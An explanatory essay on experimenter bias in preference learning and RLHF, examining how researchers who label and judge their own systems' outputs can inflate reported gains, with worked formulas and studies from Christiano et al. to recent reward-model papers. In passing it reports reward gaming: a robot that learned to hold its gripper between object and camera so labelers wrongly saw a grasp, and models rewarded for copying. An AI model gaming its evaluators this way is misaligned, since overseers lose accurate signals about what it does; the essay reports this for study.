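# Experimenter bias when alignment researchers supply and judge their own feedback

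## How preference learning works and where researchers enter it

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements of which of two or more behaviours or outputs is better. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as a good news summary or a clean backflip by a simulated robot. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one of three kinds of training that turn a raw language model into a usable product. Instruction tuning teaches the model the question-and-answer format, preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it in domains where answers can be checked.

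Preference learning is useful for tasks such as summarization, where no formula can measure quality, but the lack of a formula also makes its results hard to check. To find out whether training improved the summaries, researchers usually ask more people to judge them. Sometimes researchers judge the summaries themselves. When they score their own method's outputs, or supply the judgements used to train it, their hopes for the method can influence the reported gain.

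### The training loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a preference-learning loop for Atari games and simulated robots. The system starts by acting at random. Software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows them in pairs to a labeler, a person whose judgements go into training. The labeler picks one clip, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell". The software splits a tie evenly between the two clips and discards the "can't tell" answers.

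The picks then train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which clip a person would prefer. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the total for the clip, written r below, fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts who wins. It remains the most common basis for reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For a language model, r is usually a single score for the whole answer.

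Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 12 and 11 would also give 73%, while a difference of 3 would give 95%. Training then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. If the labeler chose A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and training adjusts the network's weights so that B scores higher next time.

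Labelers also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that they choose at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the model's confidence in any prediction at 95%. The correction handles errors that are equally likely in either direction, but not a labeler's consistent bias, because the reward model can't distinguish that bias from the goal itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeler who rewards confident answers even when they are wrong.

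A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system by trial and error to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts, as it would maximize the score in a game. Labeling continues during this training, and the software sends the labeler pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. When the team tried gathering all the labels before training, one Pong player learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The labeler is therefore needed throughout training, and a researcher who does the labeling sees the system improve in response to their own judgments.

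The last step is to evaluate whether the training worked. If the task has its own score, that score determines the answer. Otherwise, people called raters judge the trained system's output, or a language model called a model judge does so in their place. The result is usually a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which the system's output beats a baseline's.

### Four places where a researcher can step in

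**Stating the goal.** Labelers need to know what "better" means, and a researcher normally tells them. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a sentence or two of instructions per task. For a simulated robot named Ant, the instructions ranked standing upright above moving fast. The robot trained on human labels then clearly outperformed one trained on artificial labels, which a program computed from the task's own score. The researchers thought the instruction to prioritize standing upright was the likely reason.

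Hiring labelers makes researchers' influence on the labels less direct but doesn't remove it. For InstructGPT, the model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a labeling test. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors'.

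Researchers can also label the pairs themselves instead of using contractors. This practice, called self-labeling, means they supply the training judgements for their own method. It is quick, and they don't have to explain a goal that may still be changing. Saving money is rarely the reason at this scale. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

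Researchers can also bias their results by choosing which training run to show. Runs with identical settings can turn out quite differently, so showing only the best of several can mislead readers about the method, even if the report of that run is accurate. Christiano and colleagues noticed that training on a learned reward tended to be less stable than training on a real one. In their 2017 paper, each curve for human labels shows a single run, while the curves for artificial labels and ordinary reinforcement learning average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. Nothing suggests that they picked a flattering run, but a single run doesn't show how much results vary, so readers can't tell whether it was typical or lucky.

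In self-evaluation, researchers act as raters of their own system. This often occurs alongside self-labeling, but self-labeling changes the system itself, while self-evaluation changes only how it is judged. A researcher who understands the task may give cleaner labels than a stranger would, and the system may be better as a result, but it is then unclear whether the method would work as well with other people's labels.

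### Observer bias, expectancy effects and blinding

Medicine and psychology have older names for what can go wrong here.

Observer bias is a systematic shift in recorded outcomes caused by what the assessor knows, expects or hopes. The risk is high when recording an outcome requires subjective judgement and much lower for a plain fact such as a death, according to the *Observer bias* entry in Catalog of Bias, a reference work on research errors.

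An expectancy effect is a change in what subjects do, or appear to do, caused by the experimenter's expectation. *Interpersonal expectancy effects* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1978) summarised 345 experiments on the subject and described researchers who unwittingly treat their subjects in ways that make the expected response more likely. Unlike observer bias, which distorts the record of what happened, an expectancy effect changes what happens, so even a perfectly accurate record will include it. In preference learning, the people exposed to it are hired labelers and raters, who work from the researcher's instructions.

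Blinding means keeping a person in a study from knowing which treatment or system produced what they see. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline for reporting medical trials, traces the practice to Benjamin Franklin, who blindfolded people so they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable cure of the time, and showed that it was a sham. According to the paper, blinding is especially important for outcomes such as pain, but blinding the assessors is unlikely to matter when the outcome is death from any cause.

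### The 2017 experiments

The study by Christiano and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, illustrates the difference because it contains both kinds of outcome.

| Tasks | Who labeled | What decided success |
|---|---|---|
| Six robot benchmarks and seven Atari games | Contractors | The task's true reward |
| Two robot benchmarks, Reacher and Cheetah | An author | The task's true reward |
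| Three novel behaviours: a backflip, running on one leg, keeping level with other cars | The authors | Viewing by eye, with videos |

Each benchmark task came with a true reward, a score that a program computes from measures such as distance, speed or game points. The team hid it from the system during training and used it afterwards to measure what the system had learned. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as others trained directly on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were less consistent. In Enduro, a driving game, the system trained on human labels beat the standard algorithm because labelers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level.

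The researchers made choices here too. They picked the tasks, and they dropped a penalty for large torques because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. A formula then computed the scores. An author labeled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, but could raise the Cheetah robot's score only by labeling well. The harm from this is limited because the author supplied the feedback but did not judge the results, so the author's preferences could not distort the measurement of the robot's speed. The two curves may still overstate what the method achieves with ordinary labelers, because the author knew the environments and the algorithm, while the contractors were unfamiliar with both.

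The novel behaviours had no score. Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, and Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour. A third system learned to drive level with the other cars in Enduro, instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons. The authors made all of these comparisons themselves. They had said in advance that they would evaluate such cases by stating the goal in ordinary language, asking a human to judge how well the behaviour met it, and presenting videos. The paper links to videos but reports no ratings for the three behaviours, and it does not identify the judge or give the number of runs that preceded the filmed ones.

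That leaves very little doubt about the backflip itself. The claim is that the method *can* teach a robot to flip, and one clear film is enough to establish that, since a viewer is unlikely to mistake something else for a somersault that ends upright. The benchmarks also help, because success on most of fifteen tasks with an impartial score makes success on a sixteenth without one somewhat more believable. The experimenters' expectations could more easily have influenced the vaguer claims that the robot flips "consistently" and that the car stays "almost exactly even" with the others for a substantial part of the episode. Both could have been reported as numbers, for instance the share of attempts that ended in an upright landing, or the average distance to the nearest car.

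Comparisons leave even more room for researchers' expectations to affect their judgments. In OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team compared the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a reward formula that team members had spent two hours writing by hand. They judged the flip from the handwritten formula "a lot less elegant". It may have been, but elegance is very subjective, and the judges had built both systems, knew which was which and had a method to announce. Readers couldn't judge blind either, because the text told them which animation came from the new method before they could form a view. To its credit, the team published the formula, so anyone could recreate the handwritten version and run the comparison blind.

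Appearances can also mislead a judge who has no stake in the answer. The same announcement describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Labelers approved of what they saw, and training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. A true reward that measured whether the object was in the gripper would have revealed the failure immediately.

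*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the same work, obscured who had done the labeling. It said that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a "non-expert" could be enough to train the system, and gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn. The benchmark experiments support a claim about non-experts, but the backflip doesn't, because its labels came from people who had designed the algorithm. The team could have tested the claim properly by having a contractor provide the 900 labels, which would have cost less than $7 at the paper's own rate. The contractors' instructions include an entry for an "even mode" of Enduro, which has the same keep-level goal as the third novel behaviour, so the team had at least prepared to have contractors label that one.

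In the three reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, no reviewer asked who gave the labels or who judged the novel behaviours. One reviewer did find it suspicious that training on artificial labels had in some cases beaten training on the true reward. The result looked too good, and the reviewer asked for a more rigorous analysis. The reviewer could question this result because there were two numbers to compare, but there were no such numbers for the backflip.

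Christiano and colleagues said the benchmarks were a test bed and the real purpose was tasks with no reward function. Their most objective evidence therefore comes from the tasks that matter less. Language models have since widened the gap between the tasks that can be checked objectively and those that preference training is used for. Where a program can check the answer, as with many problems in mathematics and code, developers can now train on the check directly, in the verifiable-reward stage that Lambert describes. Preference training is left with the tone and helpfulness of answers, where a reported improvement is only as reliable as the people who judged it.

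## Who labels and who judges in published studies

Many AI papers don't report who judged their results, so it is hard to say how often the judges were the authors. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of computational linguistics papers on long machine-written texts, comes closest to a count. Among papers that gave some demographic details about their judges, 13% used their own authors, 31% used students and 50% used domain experts.

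The real share could be higher or lower. The 13% leaves out every paper that gave no details, and some of the "experts" may be authors, because the survey used each paper's own description. Three of the studies discussed below call their own authors experts.

Older surveys found the same gaps. *LongEval* (2023) reviewed 44 papers on summarising long documents. Of these, 11 gave no details about their raters, and another 13 used graduate students or researchers, a category that could easily include the papers' own authors. *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reviewed 173 papers, of which 29% did not report the raters' background. The median study had three raters, so a single author among them would supply a third of the judgements.

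*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which covers papers from 2018 to 2025, gives authors a separate category in its coding scheme. But it puts colleagues under "Other", together with students, experts and hired assistants, so the scheme doesn't distinguish the authors' colleagues from strangers.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form on which researchers record how they recruited and trained their evaluators and what else they know about them. An honest description of recruitment would show whether any of a study's authors served as evaluators. Yet 23% of the papers covered in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* don't even report how many evaluators they used.

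AI companies' documents also lack detail. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined what five companies had published about six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies were mostly open about how annotators compared answers, but gave limited detail on how they had chosen and trained the annotators.

None of these surveys gives a rate for preference learning as such. Individual papers do show what forms the practice takes.

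### Authors who supply the labels

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots on preferences they had supplied themselves. They describe these as "real human preferences" in the abstract and identify themselves as the source in parentheses in the methods.

The team was testing a new kind of reward model that considers what happened earlier in a clip and gives some moments more weight, rather than just adding up a separate score for each moment. The theory was that people judge a clip partly by striking events such as a fall. The authors watched pairs of three-second clips and picked the better one, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. They trained the new reward model and two older kinds on the same labels, then measured the robots' performance with the benchmarks' own scores.

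In the main results, the authors supplied the labels and a program did the scoring. The authors' hopes could still have affected the comparison between methods. On a set of maze tasks, where an expert would score 100, the new model averaged 49 with the authors' labels and the best older one averaged 24. With a program's labels, the averages were 50 and 39, so the new model's lead was more than twice as large with the authors' labels.

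Kim and colleagues' explanation, that the program ignored context, is reasonable. It preferred a robot that was closer to the goal even if the robot had flipped onto its back. But the labelers had designed a reward model around the idea that context matters, and they wrote instructions to mark down a fallen robot even if it was nearer the goal. Their labels may contain more of the pattern that the new model is good at detecting than other people's labels would. The benchmark score can't rule this out, because it measures only how well each robot did with these labels. Labels from people who had never heard of the theory would help settle the matter.

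The authors also supplied the labels and judged the results themselves. In 40 trials they compared maze robots trained on their own labels, without knowing which reward model had been used for each, and they preferred the robots trained with the new model. They skipped pairs in which both robots failed equally. Like Christiano and colleagues, they taught the one-legged Hopper to backflip and offered video as the evidence, but their Hopper learned a double backflip, from 300 comparisons.

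### Authors who judge the results

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training examples. The authors and their labmates wrote 175 starting tasks, GPT-3 produced about 52,000 more instructions, and the team trained GPT-3 on the result. This is instruction tuning rather than preference learning, but the team also had to find out whether the answers had improved.

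"Self-Instruct" first used an existing benchmark that automatically scores how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. Training raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Because the benchmark leaned towards classification, some of the paper's authors then wrote 252 tasks closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails and writing code.

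Two of those authors, described as "human experts" in the chart of the results, graded every model's answers from A to D. They agreed on standards beforehand and worked separately, using a spreadsheet with the task, a reference answer and the models' answers in random order with the names removed. By their grades, the new model's share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points below that of the early InstructGPT, and well above those of GPT-3 versions that the team had trained on public datasets.

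Wang and colleagues took more care than many teams do. The two graders agreed well on which answers were acceptable, with a kappa of 0.75 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The reported figures use only one grader's grades, but the other's showed the same trends. However, agreement can't reveal a bias that both graders share, and these two had written the test and set the grading standards together, and were co-authors of the same method.

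Removing the models' names also doesn't correct for the choice of tasks. Authors wrote the test and helped write the 175 tasks from which the training data was generated. The team checked for overlap and found only one identical instruction, "answer the following question", with different questions attached. But the starting tasks resembled the authors' own test more than they resembled the outside benchmark, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical wording. That gap may only reflect differences in length and format, or the authors' test may have suited the method a little better than an outsider's test would have.

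Authors who judge their own work sometimes report unfavorable results. Self-Instruct reports that one of its authors checked 200 training examples generated by GPT-3 and found only 54% valid in every respect. This did little harm, since the paper's argument was that the method works even with noisy data.

In *REFINE-AF*, Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025) reused the 252 tasks and the grading scale, and gave the same reason for grading the answers themselves. They applied a similar method to smaller open models and added reinforcement learning from automated feedback, so they judged the answers but did not supply preference labels. They graded each model's answers separately, without knowing which method had produced them, and found more satisfactory answers from their own method than from the original. The paper does not report how many authors graded or how often they agreed.

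The authors' grades matter more here because the automatic evidence is weaker. On the outside benchmark, the new method raised the smallest Llama 2 model's average score from 6.04 to 6.16 out of 100. It did better on 64% of the tasks, but a gain of 0.12 points is too small to show that users would notice a difference, so the case for that depends largely on the grades.

### Colleagues and hired workers

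Both teams argued that ordinary crowd workers could not judge answers to the 252 tasks, which include programming and formal logic. The developers of Tülu, a family of open language models, instead recruited 18 raters for the same tasks and 80 more from another test. The raters were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and students at the University of Washington, the developers' own institutions. They saw pairs of answers in random order, without model names, and could check them with Google or other tools.

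Colleagues have less at stake than a paper's authors, but they may know the project and want it to succeed. In the Tülu evaluation, they still judged the largest Tülu model to be worse than ChatGPT.

Hired workers have less reason than researchers to want a method to succeed, and their labels can make it look worse. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used labels from a program in most of its experiments, and its human labels came from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning. The contractors' labels gave better results than the program's in only one of nine games, and clearly worse results in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was partly because the labeler penalised deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the system learned to be passive. An author who knew how the scoring worked might have avoided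 that mistake, and the results would then have overstated how well the method works with ordinary labelers.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, paid workers at the data company Scale AI to label the training data and judge the results. The researchers still influenced the labels, because they wrote the instructions and supplied up to about 100 example comparisons per task. They also "routinely checked" their models during the project by privately labeling results themselves. They trusted one another to do this honestly, but were "epistemically uneasy about reporting these numbers".

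The researchers made one exception and judged some summaries themselves. For 30 Reddit posts and 30 news articles, they checked whether the models' summaries contained only statements that the source supported. The main model's summaries passed for 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles. Summaries from a model trained to imitate human-written ones passed for 8 posts and 19 articles.

This exception was sensible because anyone can compare a summary with its source, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the best summary. The check also helped to explain a result that worried the team. The hired workers had preferred the main model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The model was mostly copying whole sentences, and the team suspected that some workers rewarded copying because it let them quickly confirm that a summary was accurate.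 The authors' closer reading helped to show how hired workers can also be consistently wrong.

Authors' private checks are harder to assess. If authors look over their models and drop the ones that seem poor, their taste affects which models reach the hired raters. The results then depend partly on the authors' judgement, even if the paper reports only outside judgements.

### Why researchers do it themselves

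Researchers label their own data partly because it is convenient. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use, notes that crowd workers and convenience samples take less time and money than finding the right evaluators. Authors are the most convenient sample. In Ibarz and colleagues' study, someone had to label a new batch of clips about every six hours, over a training run that must have lasted around ten days at that pace.

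Managing hired workers also takes effort. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered problems with label quality only after training had finished. They noted that, in a short project, finding reliable workers can take more labels than the training itself.

Authors most often give expertise as their reason for doing the work themselves. Kim and colleagues argued that robot control needs feedback from specialists, that training outsiders takes substantial effort and that crowd workers' labels can be noisy. This is a good argument for using experts, but it doesn't show that the experts have to be the authors. The Tülu evaluation needed people who could judge code and logic, and its researchers found 18.

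Researchers also trust themselves to be careful. They may be diligent and honest, but honest people can still have observer bias, and outsiders can't easily verify how careful they were. Scale AI tested its workers by mixing in comparisons on which trusted labelers had already agreed, and dropped the workers who did badly. Kim and colleagues describe no such test of themselves. They expected their labels to be clean, yet they report that some sets of 500 comparisons took at most ten minutes, an average of at most 1.2 seconds for each pair of three-second clips. They may have sped up the videos, or the figures may contain a mistake.

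## When the same people train and judge

A researcher who labels a system's outputs and then judges the trained system can overstate the improvement, even without wishful thinking. Training on one person's labels improves the system in ways that most people would recognise, but it also fits the system to tastes particular to that person. The researcher sees both changes as improvements, while other people would, on average, notice only the first.

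### How taste inflates a gain

Suppose a rater gives each output a score s with two parts:

$$s = q + t$$

Here q is shared quality, the part of the score that other people would also give on average, and t is the rater's own taste, such as a liking for short sentences. Both are set to zero for the average output. Other raters have tastes too, but these cancel out over many raters.

Training pushes a system towards outputs with a high s. A simple stand-in for training is to generate several outputs and keep the one that the rater scores highest. That output probably has a high q. It probably has a high t as well, because outputs that happened to suit the rater had a better chance of winning. If q and t are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an output with score s is

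$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\text{var}(q)}{\text{var}(q) + \text{var}(t)} \, s$$

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The same rater measures a gain of s, but the true gain, which independent raters would find on average, is only this fraction of s. Dividing the measured gain by the true one gives

$$\frac{\text{measured gain}}{\text{true gain}} = 1 + \frac{\text{var}(t)}{\text{var}(q)}$$

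For example, suppose q has a standard deviation of 1 and t has a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the rater measures an average gain of 1.766 × 1.118, or about 1.97. The true gain is 80% of that, about 1.58, so the rater overstates the improvement by 25% despite scoring every output honestly.

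Win rates partly hide the problem because they look high whichever rater judges. The rater would prefer the chosen output to a fresh random one 94% of the time (16 times in 17), while an independent rater would prefer it about 87% of the time.

The ratio doesn't depend on the number of outputs, so picking the best of 1,000 would increase both gains but leave the inflation at 25%.

Picking the best of a batch is a technique used in practice as well as a convenient model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, with a reward model scoring up to 512 summaries at a time. It also seems to describe other kinds of training fairly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) trained small reward models on the preferences of a much larger one and measured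 how far optimisation then raised the larger model's scores. The paper concluded that the process resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. All the preferences came from a single model, so the experiment supports the best-of-16 picture but does not measure how much people's tastes differ.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the same formula to a different problem, in which the unwanted part of the score is a reward model's error in predicting its labels. The formula implies that true quality always rises with the score, but in the paper's experiments it eventually fell. The paper attributes this mostly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The 25% is therefore a guide for moderate training, not for training that pushes a system toward such unfamiliar outputs. The paper also notes that its experiments leave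 out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, a category that includes the effect of a labeler's taste.

### Co-authors and blinding

An obvious remedy is to have a different author judge the results. This removes the labeler's private taste, but colleagues tend to share some tastes. They have read the same papers, looked at the same early outputs and talked about what a good one looks like. Adding a team taste c gives

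$$s = q + c + t$$

A co-author responds to both q and c, so the inflation falls only to var(c)/var(q). Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.25 taste variance in the example belongs to the team and 0.10 to the labeler alone. The split is invented, but it shows the pattern:

| Who judges | Average measured gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The author who labeled | 1.97 | 25% |
| A co-author | 1.82 | 15% |
| People outside the team | 1.58 | None |

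Adding a third or tenth author doesn't help much. Averaging their scores cancels their private tastes and leaves the team's taste intact.

Blinding doesn't remove the inflation either, because the derivation doesn't assume that the rater knows which system produced an output. A rater who likes short sentences will still like them when the system's name is hidden, and will still measure 1.97.

In Kim and colleagues' trials of maze robots, for example, blinding protected against favouritism towards their new reward model. But if the new model fitted their labels more closely, it would have learned more of both their taste and what anyone would want, and they would have credited it for both when judging. By the formula, taste inflates the gap between two such systems by the same proportion as it inflates each system's gain.

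### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. A brain scan measures activity in thousands of small cubes called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to whatever they are studying, then report how strongly those voxels respond. If they use the same data for both steps, they overestimate the response, because some voxels were selected due to chance variation in the data, and the same variation is included in the reported result. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this "double dipping".

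They demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. The team chose voxels using all the data, then used the activity to predict which task a person was doing and what kind of object they were looking at. Both predictions were right more than 90% of the time. The team then ran the same analysis on random numbers, which contained no information about either, and did just as well.

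When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also dropped to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant. The original analysis could not show that only the object finding was real.

Circular analysis was common. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 functional MRI (brain scan) studies published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%) and couldn't tell for another 20. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to the main claim, so they did not conclude that all these studies were wrong. They called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and thought this made it attractive to authors, reviewers and editors.

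The usual safeguard is to select with one set of data and measure with another. Preference learning needs more than that. Judging fresh outputs removes the effect of luck, such as a score that was high because the rater was in a good mood, but the rater still brings the same taste to the new outputs. The judgements therefore need to come from a different person, preferably one from outside the group whose taste shaped the training.

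Hired workers can share tastes too. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of workers who had trained it. Good results would show that the model had learned to please those workers, but not that the workers were rewarding the right thing. For example, the workers liked it when the team's summarizer copied heavily, which the researchers had not wanted.

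### How large the effect could be

The formula depends on how much raters' tastes vary compared with quality. Nobody can observe that directly, but agreement between raters puts a rough ceiling on it. If two raters have independent tastes of equal variance, their scores have a correlation ρ equal to var(q) / (var(q) + var(t)), and the inflation is 1/ρ − 1. With normal scores, the chance that both pick the same output from a pair is

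$$P(\text{same choice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

In the worked example ρ is 0.8, so two raters would agree about 80% of the time. Real raters often agree less. The last column below shows the inflation that private taste would cause at each published agreement rate if it explained every disagreement.

| Who compared two outputs | Same choice | Ceiling on inflation |
|---|---|---|
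| Researchers, easiest pairs (Stiennon and colleagues) | 80% | 24% |
| Labelers with researchers (Stiennon and colleagues) | 77% | 33% |
| Researchers, main check (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 51% |
| InstructGPT's training labelers | 72.6% | 53% |
| Researchers, hardest pairs (Stiennon and colleagues) | 65% | 120% |

The true figures for private taste are probably well below these ceilings, because people also disagree when they are tired or when the two options are almost equally good, and they might choose differently themselves a week later. This noise lowers agreement but doesn't inflate a gain that the rater measures with new judgments. The ceilings don't cover team taste, because a taste that both raters share raises their agreement.

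The hardest pairs to judge were two summaries from the same trained model, which tend to be similar in quality. When quality varies less, the judges' taste has more influence on the scores. Experimenter bias is therefore a greater risk when comparing two good systems than when comparing a good system with a bad one.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) gives a similar ceiling for a different kind of task, in which trained raters scored how appropriate language learners' responses were. The variance that the raters shared was 0.871, and the variance specific to a particular rater and response, which again mixes taste with noise, was 0.391. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.45, so private taste could inflate a gain by at most 45%. The raters also differed in overall strictness, but this cancels out when they compare two systems because a strict rater marks down every response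 equally.

Evidence about team taste is scarcer. Ziegler and colleagues asked two of the paper's authors to label 100 comparisons that hired workers had already answered, and counted how often two people chose the same best sample out of four:

| Who chose | Positive writing | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
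| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

The authors agreed with each other far more than with the labelers. They may have shared a team taste, or they may simply have been more careful. If the only difference were care, author-labeler agreement should fall between the rate among authors and the rate among labelers, as it did for positive writing. For the Reddit summaries, it fell below both. The labelers seem to have shared a standard that the authors didn't, perhaps their preference for copied sentences. The margins of error, about five points on the author figures, are too wide to be sure.

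A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found no such gap. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, with an error margin of four points). But the team had trained labelers to agree with its own judgements, given them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Agreement rates alone can't show whether the labelers became more accurate or learned the team's taste, which would make them poor substitutes for outsiders.

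Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also produce a shared preference where none existed. Two authors who settle their standards together before judging, as the Self-Instruct graders did, should expect to agree more for both reasons.

### Held-out labelers and personalised reward models

A more direct test is whether people who supplied no training data also like the resulting model. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors, but didn't give them the screening test that the training labelers had taken. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did, so the training labelers' own tastes can't have accounted for much of its advantage.

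The researchers also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by people in the left-out group, slightly less than the 72.4% they predicted for people whose choices they had trained on.

InstructGPT had about 40 labelers, however, and private tastes largely cancel out in a group of that size. When a reward model learns the average taste of k labelers and the same labelers judge the result, the inflation from private taste is var(t)/var(q) divided by k. With 40 labelers, the 25% in the worked example shrinks to less than 1%. So although the test is good evidence about InstructGPT, it is weak evidence about a study in which one author did all the labeling.

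More labels from that author wouldn't help. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound on the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. Extra labels from each person shrink only the part of the bound that comes from variation in that person's own results. The part that comes from differences between people shrinks only when more people take part, so the bound is tightest when every label comes from a newly sampled person, the opposite of one author labeling 900 backflip clips.

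Even so, a labeler's taste can shape a system only if the reward model learns it, and recent work suggests that this is difficult. If people had strong and stable tastes, a reward model adapted to each person should predict their choices much better than a single model for everyone. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested this on 40 people who had each compared thousands of Reddit summaries. With 100 training comparisons from each of 20 people, a single shared model predicted 67.8% of choices, both for those 20 and for the 20 left out of training. The best personalised model reached 69.6%, but part of that lead came from building it on a newer pretrained model. With the older one, it scored 68.8%.

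In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's preferences into a shared part and a personal part, using two large sets of opinions about chatbot answers, PRISM and Community Alignment. Deleting the personal parts left accuracy on Community Alignment essentially unchanged, even for people who had supplied more than 250 comparisons. The shared part worked as well for new people as for those in the training data.

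Their method could have detected a strong taste. When they planted an artificial one in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that the method could have missed weaker tastes or tastes of a different form.

Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting error had inflated some earlier evidence for personalisation. The released code for a method called LoRe formatted the preferred answers as ordinary text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could score about 98% by detecting the punctuation. With the formatting fixed, accuracy fell to about 59%.

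*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), by contrast, found that a model could learn the habits of individual annotators, including how they explained their labels, from a few hundred examples each. The annotators judged pairs of sentences rather than choosing the better output, and each dataset had only four regular annotators. But a research team that does its own labeling also typically has a few people labeling hundreds of items each.

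Together, these results make it unlikely that private taste causes very large inflation in ordinary language tasks. Most of the disagreement among labelers looks like noise or taste too weak for a reward model to learn. The same may not hold for authors, because PRISM and Community Alignment drew on people from several countries who shared no theory of what a trained system should do, whereas Kim and colleagues were testing one.

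### When the author's preference is the goal

For some goals, the system should learn the author's taste. Only the authors had asked for Hopper's backflip, so a flip that they liked was a success by definition. Stiennon and colleagues similarly defined their task as producing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Barreto and colleagues argue that reward models should adapt to each user. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, giving everyone the same answer leaves almost half of them dissatisfied.

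If the target is the author's own preference, t is part of the quality the system should have, and the inflation disappears. The claim is also narrower, because it concerns only one person. An author's own judgements can support the claim that preference learning taught a robot a behaviour the author had in mind, or that 900 comparisons were enough to do it. If the judging is blind, they can also support the claim that one method satisfied its labeler better than another did.

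Judgements from the researchers who trained a model can't show that other people would prefer it. A team that wants to claim its model is more helpful to users needs judgements from people who resemble those users. The argument for personalisation doesn't change this, because it supports adapting a system to the person who will use it, not treating a researcher's preferences as everyone's.

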